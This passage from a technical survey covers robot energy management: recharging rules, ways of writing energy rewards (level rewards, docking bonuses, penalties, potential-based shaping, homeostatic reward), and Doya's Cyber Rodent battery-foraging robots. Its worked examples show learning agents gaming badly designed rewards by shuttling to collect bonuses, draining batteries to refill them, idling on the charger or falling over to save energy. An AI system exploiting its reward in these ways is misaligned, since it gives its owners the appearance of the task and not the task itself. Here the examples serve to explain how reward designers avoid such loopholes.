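The rate maximizer comes from a model of how animals choose food. For each leg of the route that the robot can reach on its present charge, it calculates

(charge gained − charge used on the detour) / (time spent charging + time spent on the detour)

If the current leg has the highest rate, the robot charges now. Otherwise it goes on to the next site and recalculates. A robot passing close to the charger may stop there with a half-full battery because the next chance to charge would require a long detour. It may also skip the charger if a later visit, with an emptier battery, would give it more charge for the same detour.

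In one five-site example, the fixed threshold sent the robot to the charger between every pair of sites. The table gives the time for that route and the average extra time over many random layouts of 20 sites.

| Rule | Time for the five-site route | Average extra time compared with the best plan | Average extra time when trip costs were uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 4,446 s | – | – |
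| Rate maximizer | 4,544 s | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Adaptive threshold | 5,742 s | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Fixed threshold | 6,955 s | 47.5% | 70.6% |

The first set of averages covers 83,300 trials with different layouts, batteries and currents. In the trials for the last column, the energy used for driving differed from the robot's estimate by up to 70 percent. On routes of 1,000 sites, which are far too long for an exhaustive search, the adaptive threshold took 14.8 percent longer than the rate maximizer, and the fixed threshold took 55.8 percent longer.

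This comparison probably understates how well a fixed threshold can do. The threshold was set for the worst case, so the robot charged even when it was beside the station and had plenty of charge for the next leg. A lower threshold might have done better on many routes, particularly since the solar panels removed the danger of stranding. The adaptive threshold is fairer evidence. It used the actual distances and still lost more than a tenth of the time, because it checked only whether the robot could postpone charging, while the rate maximizer also accounted for whether postponing was worthwhile.

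Wawerla and Vaughan later pointed out limits in the rate maximizer too. It gathers energy as fast as possible, which lets the robot do the most work, but it doesn't account for when the robot does that work. It also assumes that recharging is always worthwhile. Their discounted model accounts for timing and doesn't assume that recharging is always worthwhile, but it describes a much simpler world with a single work site.

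### Robotaxis and warehouse robots

Recent work on robotaxis supports using recharge thresholds that depend on location. In *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao (2026) modelled a fleet of electric taxis that serve passengers across a city and charge at a depot, with the goal of maximising profit per unit of time. They proved that each location has its own recharge threshold. Cars above it should stay in service, and only cars at or below it should return to the depot.

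If two places are otherwise alike, the threshold is at least as high at the one with the quicker or cheaper trip to the depot. It is also at least as high where there are fewer passengers or lower fares. A car near the depot in a quiet district may do well to charge early, since its next passenger could take it far away and it would have to drive back empty. The rate maximizer can stop early at a nearby charger for much the same reason.

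Afèche and colleagues used records of New York taxi trips from 2025 to compare their best policy with one that largely ignored charge until a car reached the bottom of its permitted range. That range already excluded the lowest part of the battery, for instance everything below 20 percent, to avoid stranding. Taking charge into account raised profit by at least 10.5 percent, and simple rules based on the thresholds achieved more than 80 percent of that improvement.

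Their model also has a best policy in which cars leave the depot only when charged to the top of the permitted range, which might be 80 percent of the battery. This differs from Wawerla and Vaughan's 24 percent because the objectives differ. The model maximizes profit per unit of time, which counts a fare next week as much as one today. Every visit to the depot also takes a fixed amount of time for driving and setting up, so fewer, longer charges keep more cars on the road.

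The warehouse robots in Bischoff and colleagues' simulation were under more time pressure, because orders piled up whenever too many of them were away charging. Fixed rules that charged them to between 80 and 100 percent caused long delays and pushed queues past their limits. Among the rules that let robots charge without interruption, the best one stopped at 40 percent when orders were waiting and at full when none were. Allowing the warehouse to call robots back early also cut the average time per order by 33 percent for robots that would otherwise have charged to full. These rules have no discount factor, but waiting orders make delay undesirable in much the same way.

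### The cue-deficit rule

All these methods need estimates of travel times and energy rates. A simpler rule uses only what the robot senses at the moment. In *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, McFarland and Spier (1997) programmed real robots to choose between working and refuelling by multiplying two numbers for each activity. The *deficit* is how far the robot's charge or completed work falls short of what it should be. The *cue* is how strongly its sensors indicate that it can refuel or work where it is. The robot chooses the activity with the larger product.

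Suppose a robot's energy deficit is 0.7 and it sees the charger's light faintly, for a cue of 0.5 and a product of 0.35. Its work deficit is only 0.4, but there is work right in front of it, for a cue of 0.9 and a product of 0.36. The product for work is higher, so the robot works. A little later its battery is lower, and the same faint light is enough to make it go to the charger.

The multiplication can be justified by Sibly and McFarland's 1976 assumption that the harm from a deficit grows with its square, so that being twice as short of energy is four times as bad. If an action reduces a deficit *d* at a rate *r*, then *d*² falls at a rate of 2*dr*. Choosing the larger product of deficit and rate therefore reduces the total harm as fast as possible at that moment. According to Wawerla, Sibly and McFarland chose the square for mathematical convenience.

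The rule fails when the charger is out of sight, because the cue is then zero and so is the product, however empty the battery. Spier's remedy was an *ambient cue*, a small constant that represents the expectation that a charger exists somewhere. With it, a robot that is low enough on charge will search for one.

Wawerla and Vaughan's main objection is that the rule ignores what the robot loses by switching between activities. Suppose their robot is at the charger, and the product for charging is slightly larger than the product for work. After a minute, its energy deficit has shrunk enough that the product for work is larger, so it leaves. But a minute of charging supplies only 120 ampere-seconds and the round trip uses 340, so the robot would have done better to stay. A strong cue at the charger can keep it there longer, but how much longer depends on the sensors, not the length of the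 trip. The rule also doesn't take the future into account, so Wawerla and Vaughan find it hard to see how it could handle discounted work.

The cue-deficit rule did well in Spier and McFarland's own simulations, where an agent had to maintain its supply of two resources. Only one rival beat it, and only in one kind of environment. That rival took distance into account: it chose the resource with the lowest estimated cost, and if that resource was out of sight, it went for the closest one. Wawerla judged from the published graphs that the two performed about equally well overall. Ignoring distance apparently did little harm to the cue-deficit rule's performance in those environments, but they did not include the long trips and discounted work for which Wawerla and Vaughan built their model.

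## Ways to write an energy reward, and what each one does

A robot rewarded only for its work has reason to charge exactly as much as the work justifies. Adding an energy reward changes how much charging is worthwhile, by an amount that depends on the formula. The differences are easiest to see with an invented robot simple enough to analyze by hand.

The robot's battery holds 10 units. Travel between the charger and the work site takes one step and uses one unit each way. Each step of work earns 1 point and uses 1 unit, and each step on the charger adds 2 units. If the robot always charges fully and works until it has just enough left to return to the charger, it charges for five steps, drives for one, works for eight and drives back for one. It earns 8 points in 15 steps, or 0.53 points per step.

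An outing with *k* steps of work uses k + 2 units and lasts k + 2 steps, and the charging takes half as long again. The robot therefore averages

k / (1.5 × (k + 2))

points per step. The average rises with *k*, so the longest outing is best. Six-step outings bring in 0.5 points per step and two-step outings only 0.33. There is no discounting in this measure, so unlike Wawerla and Vaughan's robot, this one has no reason to leave the charger early. A robot that never recharges soon stops earning, and its average sinks toward zero. The task alone is thus reason enough to charge, and each energy reward below can be judged by whether the eight-step outing stays best once the designer has added it.

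### Paying for the state of charge

The most direct energy reward is a *level reward*, which gives the robot *w* times its state of charge at every step. The robot gets *w* points per step with a full battery and none with an empty one. It can increase its total reward by returning home early to top up, because that keeps its average charge higher.

| Work steps per outing | Steps in the cycle | Work points per step | Average state of charge | Best choice when *w* is |
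|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 0.53 | 50% | below 1/3 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.50 | 60% | between 1/3 and 5/9 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 70% | between 5/9 and 10/9 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 80% | between 10/9 and 5/3 |
| 0 (never leaves) | – | 0 | 100% | above 5/3 |

For example, cutting the outing from eight steps to six reduces work by 1/30 of a point per step and raises the average charge by a tenth. The cut increases the total reward if a tenth of *w* is more than 1/30, which means *w* must be more than 1/3.

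A designer might well pick w = 1, reasoning that a full battery should count about as much as a step of work. The robot would then halve its outings and do a sixth less work. The owner would have to measure the output to notice the loss, because the robot would still go out, work, return and charge.

Shorter outings can be worthwhile if the robot must be ready for emergencies at any moment. Spare charge then has a value that the points for routine work leave out, and a level reward is a reasonable way to include it. The reward is a problem when the designer adds it only to make sure that the robot charges, which it already had an incentive to do.

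Recent work still proposes level rewards. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) reviews ways of giving machines something like interoception, the body's monitoring of its own condition. Candia-Rivera suggests a reward equal to the task reward minus λ times a cost, where the cost grows as energy, temperature or mechanical strain leaves a preferred range, and says this may prevent success at the task from making up for a failing internal state. A weighted sum can't guarantee that, because with a small enough λ, enough task reward will always outweigh the cost, just as the small robot keeps running its battery down to nothing when *w* is below 1/3.

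The preferred range is still an improvement on the plain level reward. Suppose the small robot loses reward only while its charge is below 20 percent, in proportion to the shortfall. An eight-step outing ends with one step at 10 percent and one at zero, for a total shortfall of 0.3. A six-step outing never goes below 20 percent, so it incurs no penalty. The robot switches to six-step outings when λ passes 5/3, and raising λ further makes no difference because there is no penalty left to avoid. With an excessive weight, the owner therefore loses only about 6 percent of the work, compared with all of it under the plain level reward.

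### A bonus for docking

A designer may reward recharging itself by giving the robot *c* points each time it arrives at the charger. The Cyber Rodents' reward of 1 for each captured battery pack is a bonus of this general kind.

With the bonus, an outing earns k + c points, and the average becomes

(k + c) / (1.5 × (k + 2))

When *c* is below 2, this still rises with *k*, so the bonus doesn't change the best policy. At exactly 2, outings of every length earn the same. Above 2, the shortest outing, which includes no work, earns the most. The robot drives out and back, collects the bonus, charges for one step and leaves again. At *c* = 3, this earns 1 point per step, while outings with eight steps of work earn 0.73.

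As the weight of the level reward increases, the robot gradually does less work. The docking bonus has no effect until it reaches the threshold, at which point the robot stops working entirely. A designer who sees perfect behaviour with a bonus of 1.5 therefore learns little about how the robot will behave with a bonus of 2.5.

Paying the bonus only if the robot arrives nearly empty, say with 2 units or fewer, doesn't fix the problem. A robot that has just docked with 2 units can charge for one step, drive out and back, and dock with 2 units again. It still collects the bonus every three steps, and now its battery always stays close to empty.

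Rewarding each unit of charge the robot takes on is a little better, because a trip that uses hardly any charge then earns hardly any bonus, but it also rewards the robot for having used energy. Suppose the small robot can spin its wheels beside the charger and burn 4 units in one step. Two steps of charging replace them, so the robot takes on 4 units every three steps, twice the rate of an ordinary work cycle. Once the reward passes 0.8 points per unit, the robot earns the most by draining its battery on purpose and refilling it.

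### A penalty for going flat

Another approach is to give no reward for charging and subtract *P* points when the battery runs out away from the charger. Suppose a person then carries the robot home, which takes as long as the robot's own trip would have taken. If the robot runs out on a fraction *p* of its outings, always on the way back, an eight-step outing earns 8 − *pP* points on average. Staying on the charger earns nothing, so the robot should keep working if *pP* is below 8 and never leave the charger if it is above 8. With one failure in 20 outings, the threshold is a penalty of 160 points.

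A robot can usually lower its chance of failing by keeping a reserve, which makes the penalty less all-or-nothing than it has looked so far. Suppose eight-step outings fail one time in 20, and six-step outings, which end with 2 units to spare, fail one time in 100. The shorter outing becomes better when *P* passes about 13, and the robot stays at home only when *P* passes 600. Between those values, the robot does what the designer wanted. This range gives the designer a far wider margin for error than the level reward or the docking bonus does.

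The penalty *P* should equal the owner's loss from having to fetch the robot. If that loss is worth 20 steps of work, *P* should be 20, and the robot that keeps a reserve is making the choice its owner would make. Even staying at home is the right decision if the loss from a rescue really is large enough. An energy reward that measures a real loss belongs with the task reward and doesn't distort it.

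The penalty's weakness appears during training, because an untrained robot strands itself far more often than a trained one. If it fails on half its outings, staying at home is better than going out whenever *P* exceeds 16, and a robot that stays at home never gets the practice that would lower its failure rate. This may partly explain why two of the three drone policies that Theile and colleagues trained without protection never took off.

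### Paying for gains and charging for losses

The docking bonus fails because the robot can collect it repeatedly without losing any of it. A *signed* reward prevents this. It equals *w* times the change in the state of charge, so the small robot gains 0.2*w* for each step on the charger and loses 0.1*w* for each step of driving or working.

Over a complete cycle the battery returns to its starting level, so the gains and losses add up to exactly zero. This is true of eight-step outings, shuttling back and forth, and spinning the wheels. Each cycle's average reward is therefore the same as it was from work alone, and the eight-step outing remains the best however large *w* is.

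A group at the University of Tsukuba built outdoor robots around a similar quantity. The robots measured the current flowing into and out of the battery during each action, and used the resulting energy balance as their only measure for choosing and learning survival strategies. Maximizing this balance alone favors actions that gain more energy or use less, but gives a robot no reason to spend energy on a task. When the designer adds the balance to a task reward, the gains and losses cancel over each charging cycle, so the task reward determines which behavior scores best.

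The signed reward's gains and losses cancel only if the battery returns to its starting charge. Suppose the small robot has a full battery and its owner will scrap it in ten steps. The best use of those steps is to drive out and work for nine, which earns 9 points and empties the battery. The signed reward subtracts *w* for the lost charge, and the robot never recharges to earn it back. If *w* is above 9, the robot scores higher by staying on the charger until the end, even though nobody will use the charge it saves.

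### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide a learning program is known as *reward shaping*, and loopholes like the docking bonus are an old problem with it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives a number to every state, and for each move from one state to the next adds

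γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged whatever potential the designer picks.

The proof is mostly cancellation. Over a run of T steps, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two equal. Only the ends survive:

total added reward = γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

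The robot can't change its first state. In a run that never ends, the term for the latest state shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits. The potential then adds the same total to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

If a run ends, the potential must also be zero in the terminal state, whatever charge the battery holds. For the robot about to be scrapped, with Φ equal to *w* times the state of charge and no discounting, the last move therefore subtracts *w* times the remaining charge. The robot that worked has already lost *w* points by draining its battery, while the robot that stayed on the charger loses the same *w* at the end. The shaping total is −*w* in both cases, so the two runs differ only by the 9 points for work.

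*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, if the designer knows nothing further about the environment, no other added reward is guaranteed to be safe, apart from rescaling the original reward. Some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping schemes came from rewards that were not based on a potential. The docking bonus has the same defect, because any function of the state that rises on every arrival at the charger must fall again on every departure. An unsafe form can still be harmless, as a bonus of 1 is for the small robot, but the designer has to know trip lengths and energy rates to be sure.

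An energy reward that cannot distort the task also cannot give the robot a lasting reason to charge. A robot that runs flat on its first outing and never moves again collects exactly the same total of this shaping reward as one that recharges for years, provided both start with the same charge. Whether the robot has a lasting reason to charge therefore depends entirely on the task.

Shaping can change how quickly the robot learns. Many learning programs keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a program whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaping reward. A potential based on the battery is in effect a first guess that well-charged states are good, which experience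 then corrects.

*A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* suggests a head start of this kind for a robot that learns how to behave with people. The action "recharge batteries" would get a high starting value when energy is low, as a kind of instinct. Unlike a potential, this favours one action over others in the same state, so Wiewiora's proof doesn't cover it exactly. Learning can still revise this starting value too.

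A good potential can help the vacuum that passes its point of no return at step 50 but gets no sign of trouble until step 100. The state of charge alone is a poor choice because it falls at the same rate whichever way the vacuum drives. A better choice is the charge that would remain after driving home. Each step away from the dock lowers it by two units, one for the energy used and one for the longer trip back, while each step toward the dock leaves it unchanged. The vacuum would get a signal at every move, and recharging at the dock would restore the lost points. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distance estimates like this one and from subgoals. Wu and colleagues' reward for staying within reach of a charger gave their farm robot a similarly prompt signal, but without the guarantee.

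### Homeostatic reward

Psychologists and neuroscientists arrived at a nearly identical formula while trying to explain where an animal's rewards come from. In the 1940s Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce *drives* such as hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a reward that a learning program can use. The body has a *set point* for each quantity it regulates, and the drive D measures how far the present state is from it:

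D = (Σ |set point − present value|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the regulated quantities, and *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive grows. The homeostatic reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = D(state) − D(next state)

For a robot whose set point is a full battery, the simplest drive is the missing fraction of charge, and the homeostatic reward is then the signed change in charge. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the missing fraction, so an emptier robot earns more for the same amount of charge. Charging from zero to 20 percent reduces the drive from 1 to 0.64 and earns 0.36, while charging from 80 percent to full earns 0.04. A drive of any shape returns to its starting value at the end of a cycle, so the shape affects when the reward arrives but not the undiscounted total, which is zero.

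This squared version is much like the cue-deficit rule. Keramati and Gutkin show that, for small outcomes, their reward roughly equals the size of the outcome multiplied by a measure of how deprived the animal is. The cue-deficit rule uses a similar product to pick the next activity directly, while homeostatic reinforcement learning feeds the reward into a program that also learns what comes later.

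Keramati and Gutkin illustrate the difference with experiments in which a signal came before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to warm themselves at the signal, and the drop in their temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal came without the injection, they overheated. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response, accepting a small deviation in temperature to offset a larger one later. A robot with such a reward could learn to top up before a long trip, even when its battery is nearly full.

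#### What discounting leaves behind

Homeostatic reward differs from potential-based shaping by one small term. Let the potential be minus the drive, so that Φ = −D. The shaping reward is then D(state) − γD(next state), and

D(state) − D(next state) = [D(state) − γD(next state)] − (1 − γ)D(next state)

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping and cannot change the best policy. The rest is a level penalty, applied at every step and equal to the drive multiplied by (1 − γ). Suppose γ is 0.99 and a robot charges from 50 to 70 percent, which lowers a simple drive from 0.5 to 0.3. The homeostatic reward is 0.2, which is the shaping part of 0.203 minus the level penalty of 0.003.

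That small penalty is the only lasting incentive. Keramati and Gutkin prove the same thing in another form. For every path that ends at the set point, the discounted total of the rewards equals the initial drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted total of the drives along the way. A policy that maximizes the reward therefore also minimizes the discounted deviation from the set point. Without discounting, this no longer holds, because the total reward depends only on the first and last states, and a path with dangerous swings earns as much as a direct one. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be why animals discount rewards.

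In their theory the animal has no other goal, so even a tiny level penalty determines its behavior, whereas a robot with a task also earns points for work. For the small robot with a simple drive, adding *w* times the homeostatic reward to those points has the same effect on the best policy as adding a level reward with a weight of (1 − γ)w. At a discount factor of 0.99, *w* has to reach about 37 before six-step outings become better than eight-step ones, and about 170 before the robot stays on the charger. At 0.999, the first threshold rises to nearly 340. Homeostatic reward is therefore much safer to add than a plain level reward of the same weight, but also much less effective at keeping the battery charged.

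The homeostatic reward also adds little to what the robot loses by running flat. At a discount factor of 0.99, the small robot leaving the charger with a full battery has about 55 points of discounted work ahead of it, and it would lose all of them by going flat for good. With a weight of 1, the homeostatic reward adds at most one point to that loss.

If the designer removes the task reward and leaves only the homeostatic one, the best policy for this robot is to sit on the charger with a full battery. Animals rarely have that option, because their food runs out or turns up somewhere else. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated bodily quantity. A clean floor has no such quantity unless the designer invents one, as McFarland and Spier did by giving their robots a work deficit alongside the energy deficit.

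#### Where to put the set point

The set point can be lower than a full battery. A designer who wanted to limit wear might choose 80 percent, and the drive would then grow as the charge moved above or below that level. A robot at 100 percent could earn reward by draining its battery toward 80 percent. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) discusses the alternative of counting only the deficit, so that an agent with a surplus has no incentive to drain it. It also derives Keramati and Gutkin's reward from a general theory of how to control the whole distribution of an agent's returns, which suggests that the formula is not arbitrary.

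Adding a bonus to a set point brings back some of the problems of the docking bonus. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed reward T to each meal of very tasty food, whether or not the animal was hungry. With a squared drive and meals of size K, each meal then gives the same reward as it would without the bonus if the set point were higher by T/(2K). Their simulated animals settled above the original set point. For a robot with a set point of 80 percent that charges in steps of 10 percent, a bonus of only 0.02 per step gives each step the reward it would have with a set point of 90 percent.

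### How homeostatic rewards have performed

*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct comparison of homeostatic rewards. They used deep reinforcement learning to train agents with simulated bodies and continuous control of movement to keep their internal states stable, and tried several reward definitions from earlier studies. Rewards based on the change in drive from one step to the next performed best.

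Keramati and Gutkin's identity helps to explain why a reward based on the difference in drive might work better than a plain penalty on the drive. In a run that never ends, the two have the same best policy, so any advantage must come from easier learning. With the difference, the agent can tell immediately from the reward whether its last action helped, whereas a plain penalty mostly reflects how hungry the agent already was.

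If running out of energy ends the run, the plain penalty and the difference reward also no longer have the same best policy. Under the plain penalty, a dead agent stops losing points, so an agent facing a long period of low energy may do best to die early. Theile and colleagues' drones had this problem at the higher discount factor. Under the difference reward, an agent loses points as its drive rises and never regains them if it dies, which is equivalent to staying at that drive for ever. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses this arrangement in some of its simulations, where the reward is 100 times the reduction in a squared drive and the run ends as soon as an agent's energy leaves its permitted range. Resetting the drive to zero at death would satisfy Ng and colleagues' condition, but it would also give the agent back its lost points when it dies.

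Later work applied the difference reward to bodies that were harder to control and to longer periods. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, simulated a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints that had to find two kinds of food, each supplying a different nutrient. The reward was again 100 times the fall in a squared drive. When the robot ate food that raised one nutrient by 0.1, it earned 9 points if the deficit was 0.5, earned 1 point if the deficit was 0.1, and lost 1 point if there was no deficit. The robot learned both to walk and to forage, with no reward for walking.

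Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a household robot that has to balance charging, temperature control, housework and the replacement of parts. Their simulation contains only the two nutrients, but changing the weights on the two drives changed the long-term pattern of what the robot ate. These weights balance the nutrients as *w* balances charging and work, and somebody still has to choose them. To make training easier, the reward also included a small penalty for body tilt and motor torque, so it was not based entirely on homeostasis.

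Evidence from physical robots is thinner. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, covers simulations with camera images, continuous movement and several competing needs. For real-world systems it cites one 2024 preprint, by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, on integrated robot behaviour, and describes the approach as robust on that basis. The review also notes the mathematical link to Ng and colleagues' shaping, and presents the framework as a way for robots to learn without a reward defined outside their own bodies. This is true of the signal's source, since the robot can compute it from its own gauges, but the designer still picks the set point and the shape of the drive, which evolution has settled in animals.

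These experiments are good evidence that a homeostatic reward can teach an agent to look after its internal state. None of them added the reward to a separate job and measured how much of the job got done, so they leave open how much work an owner would give up by using it.

### Penalties on energy use

Many robots have another kind of energy reward, a penalty for *using* energy. It encourages economical movement but doesn't make a robot seek out a charger. It is easy to confuse with a reward for energy upkeep because both formulas add a weight λ times an energy term to the task reward. In the penalty for a legged robot, the energy term is typically the negative of the motors' effort.

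The penalty can keep a robot at home, just as a level reward can. If the small robot loses λ points for every unit of energy it uses, an eight-step outing earns 8 − 10λ, so above λ = 0.8 it should never leave. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case in a simulated robot dog. The dog learned to run with a penalty weight of 0.01 but crawled with 0.1, although 0.1 worked well when the task was to walk.

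They looked for a way to put the task first without choosing a weight at all. A learning program improves its policy by following a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the network's numbers to improve the score fastest. Peri and colleagues compute one gradient for the task, g_R, and another for saving energy, g_E. They then remove from the second whatever lies along the first:

g_E − (g_R·g_E / g_R·g_R) g_R

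The remainder is at right angles to the task gradient, so a small change in that direction saves energy and leaves task performance almost the same. The program follows both the task gradient and the remainder, scaling the remainder down whenever it is larger. This reasoning holds only for small changes, so unlike the shaping theorem, it offers no guarantee about the final policy.

On ten simulated tasks with four-legged and humanoid robots, the method cut energy use by an average of 64 percent compared with training without an energy penalty, with similar task performance. Energy here means the total torque of the motors, a stand-in for the current they would draw. A related method that removed the overlap only when the two gradients conflicted did badly, and on the humanoid tasks its robots saved energy by falling over and hardly moving.

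Peri and colleagues also tested a real Unitree Go2, a robot dog that runs for one to four hours on a charge. With their method, the robot drew about 20 percent less current while walking than with the best penalty they could tune by hand, and about 13 percent less than with the manufacturer's controller. The hand-tuned penalty did equally well when the robot was standing. A policy trained with no energy penalty made such large jumps that they left it out of the walking comparison, so in that case saving energy seems to have made the robot safer too.

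All the policies on the real robot were also rewarded for moving like the manufacturer's controller. In earlier attempts without this reward, the policies saved torque in strange ways. One robot stood as tall as it could and took short, rapid steps. Another walked on two legs and dragged the other two. Both gaits satisfied the energy measure and the task reward, but these didn't cover everything the designers cared about.

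Economical movement does help with recharging indirectly, because it makes each charge last longer. If the small robot used half a unit for each step of work, it could work for 16 steps per outing and would average 0.70 points per step, 30 percent more than before. Its task reward already includes the full benefit of that saving. As with charging, a separate energy term is useful mainly because it can reward the saving immediately, while the extra work the saving makes possible comes many steps later.

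## The Cyber Rodent: robots rewarded for capturing batteries

In the early 2000s Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist working in Japan, began a project on robots that had to find their own batteries, which he called Cyber Rodents. The robots earned reward each time they captured a battery pack. Doya ran the experiments with Eiji Uchibe, Stefan Elfwing and others. Their work shows what can happen when a designer rewards a robot directly for gaining energy and gives it no other task.

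### Two aims and no task

In an early account of the project, Doya wrote that hunger, thirst and pain help an animal stay alive, and that sexual drive and love help it reproduce. He suspected that even the pursuit of fame and money stems from these two goals. The project was meant to find out what a machine would have to learn, and how, if it lived under the same two constraints of self-preservation and self-reproduction.

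A Cyber Rodent was 22 centimetres long, weighed 1.75 kilograms and drove on two wheels at up to 1.3 metres per second. It had a wide-angle camera and infrared sensors for judging distance. Battery packs with colored lights on top stood around the floor, and the robot recharged by latching onto one with a magnetic jaw. Unlike a robot vacuum, which returns to one dock in a known place, a Cyber Rodent had to search for each charge.

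The robots reproduced in software because they couldn't build copies of themselves. Each had "genes", a list of numbers that set parts of its control program. Two robots facing each other at close range could exchange these lists through their infrared ports, an exchange the group called mating. The program then mixed and slightly altered the lists to make the next generation.

In his doctoral thesis, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, Elfwing (2007) explains that the robots had no task because he wanted to judge them on their ability to survive and reproduce, not on "some arbitrary task". He also rejected the usual ways of avoiding the battery problem, such as powering the robot through a cable, as Floreano and Mondada did with the Khepera, or through an electrified floor. The need to stop and recharge was part of what he was studying.

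Foraging for batteries therefore competed with mating for a robot's time, and neither activity produced anything for an owner. Doya did not expect such robots to do housework or care for patients in the near future, and compared the pleasure of watching them to "high-tech bonsai art".

MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent* (2004) describes a visit to the laboratory. Two robots circled each other in a mating dance, others foraged, and one sat still. Doya called that one lazy because it wouldn't spend energy to get a reward. If the reward had depended on battery level, the robot would have received it for sitting still with a full battery, but it received nothing because the reward was for captures.

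### From counting batteries to counting offspring

In one of the first experiments, a Cyber Rodent started by sending random commands to its wheels. It learned which movements led to capturing a battery pack, until it could drive straight to the nearest one. Its genes held the settings of the learning program, such as how fast it updated its memory and how much it explored at random. Doya's group scored each simulated robot by the number of packs it captured, bred from the best, and confirmed that the evolved settings helped real robots learn.

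The next version, which Elfwing summarizes in his thesis, also put the length of each charge under genetic control. A small network chose between ready-made behaviors, and after the robot captured a pack, the network calculated how long to recharge from it. The group had only a few robots, so each one hosted a population of control programs that took turns controlling it.

Elfwing and his colleagues still used the number of packs captured as the score, but they compared two ways of using it. In one, a central program picked the parents. In the other, each control program kept the genes of the best partner it had met. With the same score, central selection produced programs that captured more packs, while selection by the robots themselves produced programs that mated more. Mating didn't count toward the score, but programs that mated often had more chances to spread their genes.

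Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, then dropped the score. A program could leave offspring only by mating, and its chance of doing so depended on the robot's charge at that moment. The robots therefore needed charge to reproduce, much as Toda's robot needed fungus to collect uranium. The programs learned to forage and mate by reinforcement learning during their lives. The group transferred the best programs to two real robots, where they learned about as well as they had in simulation.

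### A threshold instead of a weight

Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (2009), used thresholds instead of weights to combine several rewards. The robot maximizes the long-run average of one reward, r₁, while the average of each other reward must stay at or above a set level:

average of rᵢ ≥ Gᵢ, for i = 2, 3, …, m

If r₂ is 1 when the robot captures a battery pack and 0 otherwise, G₂ is the lowest acceptable capture rate, which makes the constraint on r₂ an energy constraint. Uchibe and Doya call r₁ the *intrinsic* reward. The robot computes it from its own sensors, and it is nonzero at most steps. The other rewards are *extrinsic* and typically come only with important events such as a collision or a capture.

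The method is a form of policy gradient learning. A list of numbers, θ, determines the policy, and the program estimates a gradient for each reward. After each episode it checks which constraints are active, meaning that the average reward has fallen to the threshold or below. If none are, it simply follows g₁, the gradient of the intrinsic reward. Otherwise it makes the update

θ ← θ + α₁Pg₁ + α_d d

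where α₁ and α_d set the sizes of the steps. The matrix P removes from g₁ any part that would change the rewards under active constraints. The *restoration move* d pushes those rewards back up toward their thresholds.

Suppose θ has only two numbers, and g₁ is (3, −1). The intrinsic reward would rise fastest if the program raised the first number and lowered the second by a third as much. But the rate of battery capture depends only on the second number, with a gradient of (0, 1), and the rate is already below its threshold. P turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), so the program raises the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The restoration move then raises the second number, which raises the rate of capture.

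With one active constraint, P does the same subtraction that Peri and colleagues later used to keep energy saving from interfering with a legged robot's task. In this example, the subtraction prevents whatever else the robot maximizes from compromising its energy supply.

#### What the thresholds did

Uchibe and Doya first tested the method on a small artificial problem with three states, one intrinsic reward and three constraints. The method found the best policy that met all three constraints. A program that maximized the sum of the four rewards earned more intrinsic reward but broke one constraint throughout. In one state, it learned to prefer an action that gained 3 points under two of the rewards and lost 1 point under the reward whose constraint it broke. A third program pursued the intrinsic reward only when all the constraints were met. It learned to satisfy the constraints, but more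 slowly, and it failed to maximize the intrinsic reward.

They then simulated a robot arm that earned intrinsic reward for moving close to any of four objects. It also received a negative extrinsic reward for touching a star and a positive one for touching a square. With the threshold on extrinsic reward set at 0, the arm learned to avoid the star after about 1,000 episodes. Raising the threshold to 0.5 required the arm to seek out the square, which it touched more and more often while its touches on the other objects gradually fell to zero.

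Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, applied the method to three real Cyber Rodents. The robots drove around a walled 6 by 5 metre field with four obstacles and many battery packs. The extrinsic rewards covered collisions, battery captures and matings. The intrinsic reward depended on the sight of battery packs and other robots, and evolved as the robots exchanged genes.

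Learning was slow, and the robots took longer to stop hitting things than in the group's earlier experiments. After about 130 minutes, all three had learned to forage and captured enough battery packs to keep running. Without the constraints, a robot that maximized its intrinsic reward just wandered. Uchibe and Doya conclude that maximizing the intrinsic reward alone is meaningless from the experimenter's point of view. In their design, they used the intrinsic reward only to aid learning and set the thresholds to specify everything they wanted from the robot.

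#### Choosing the threshold

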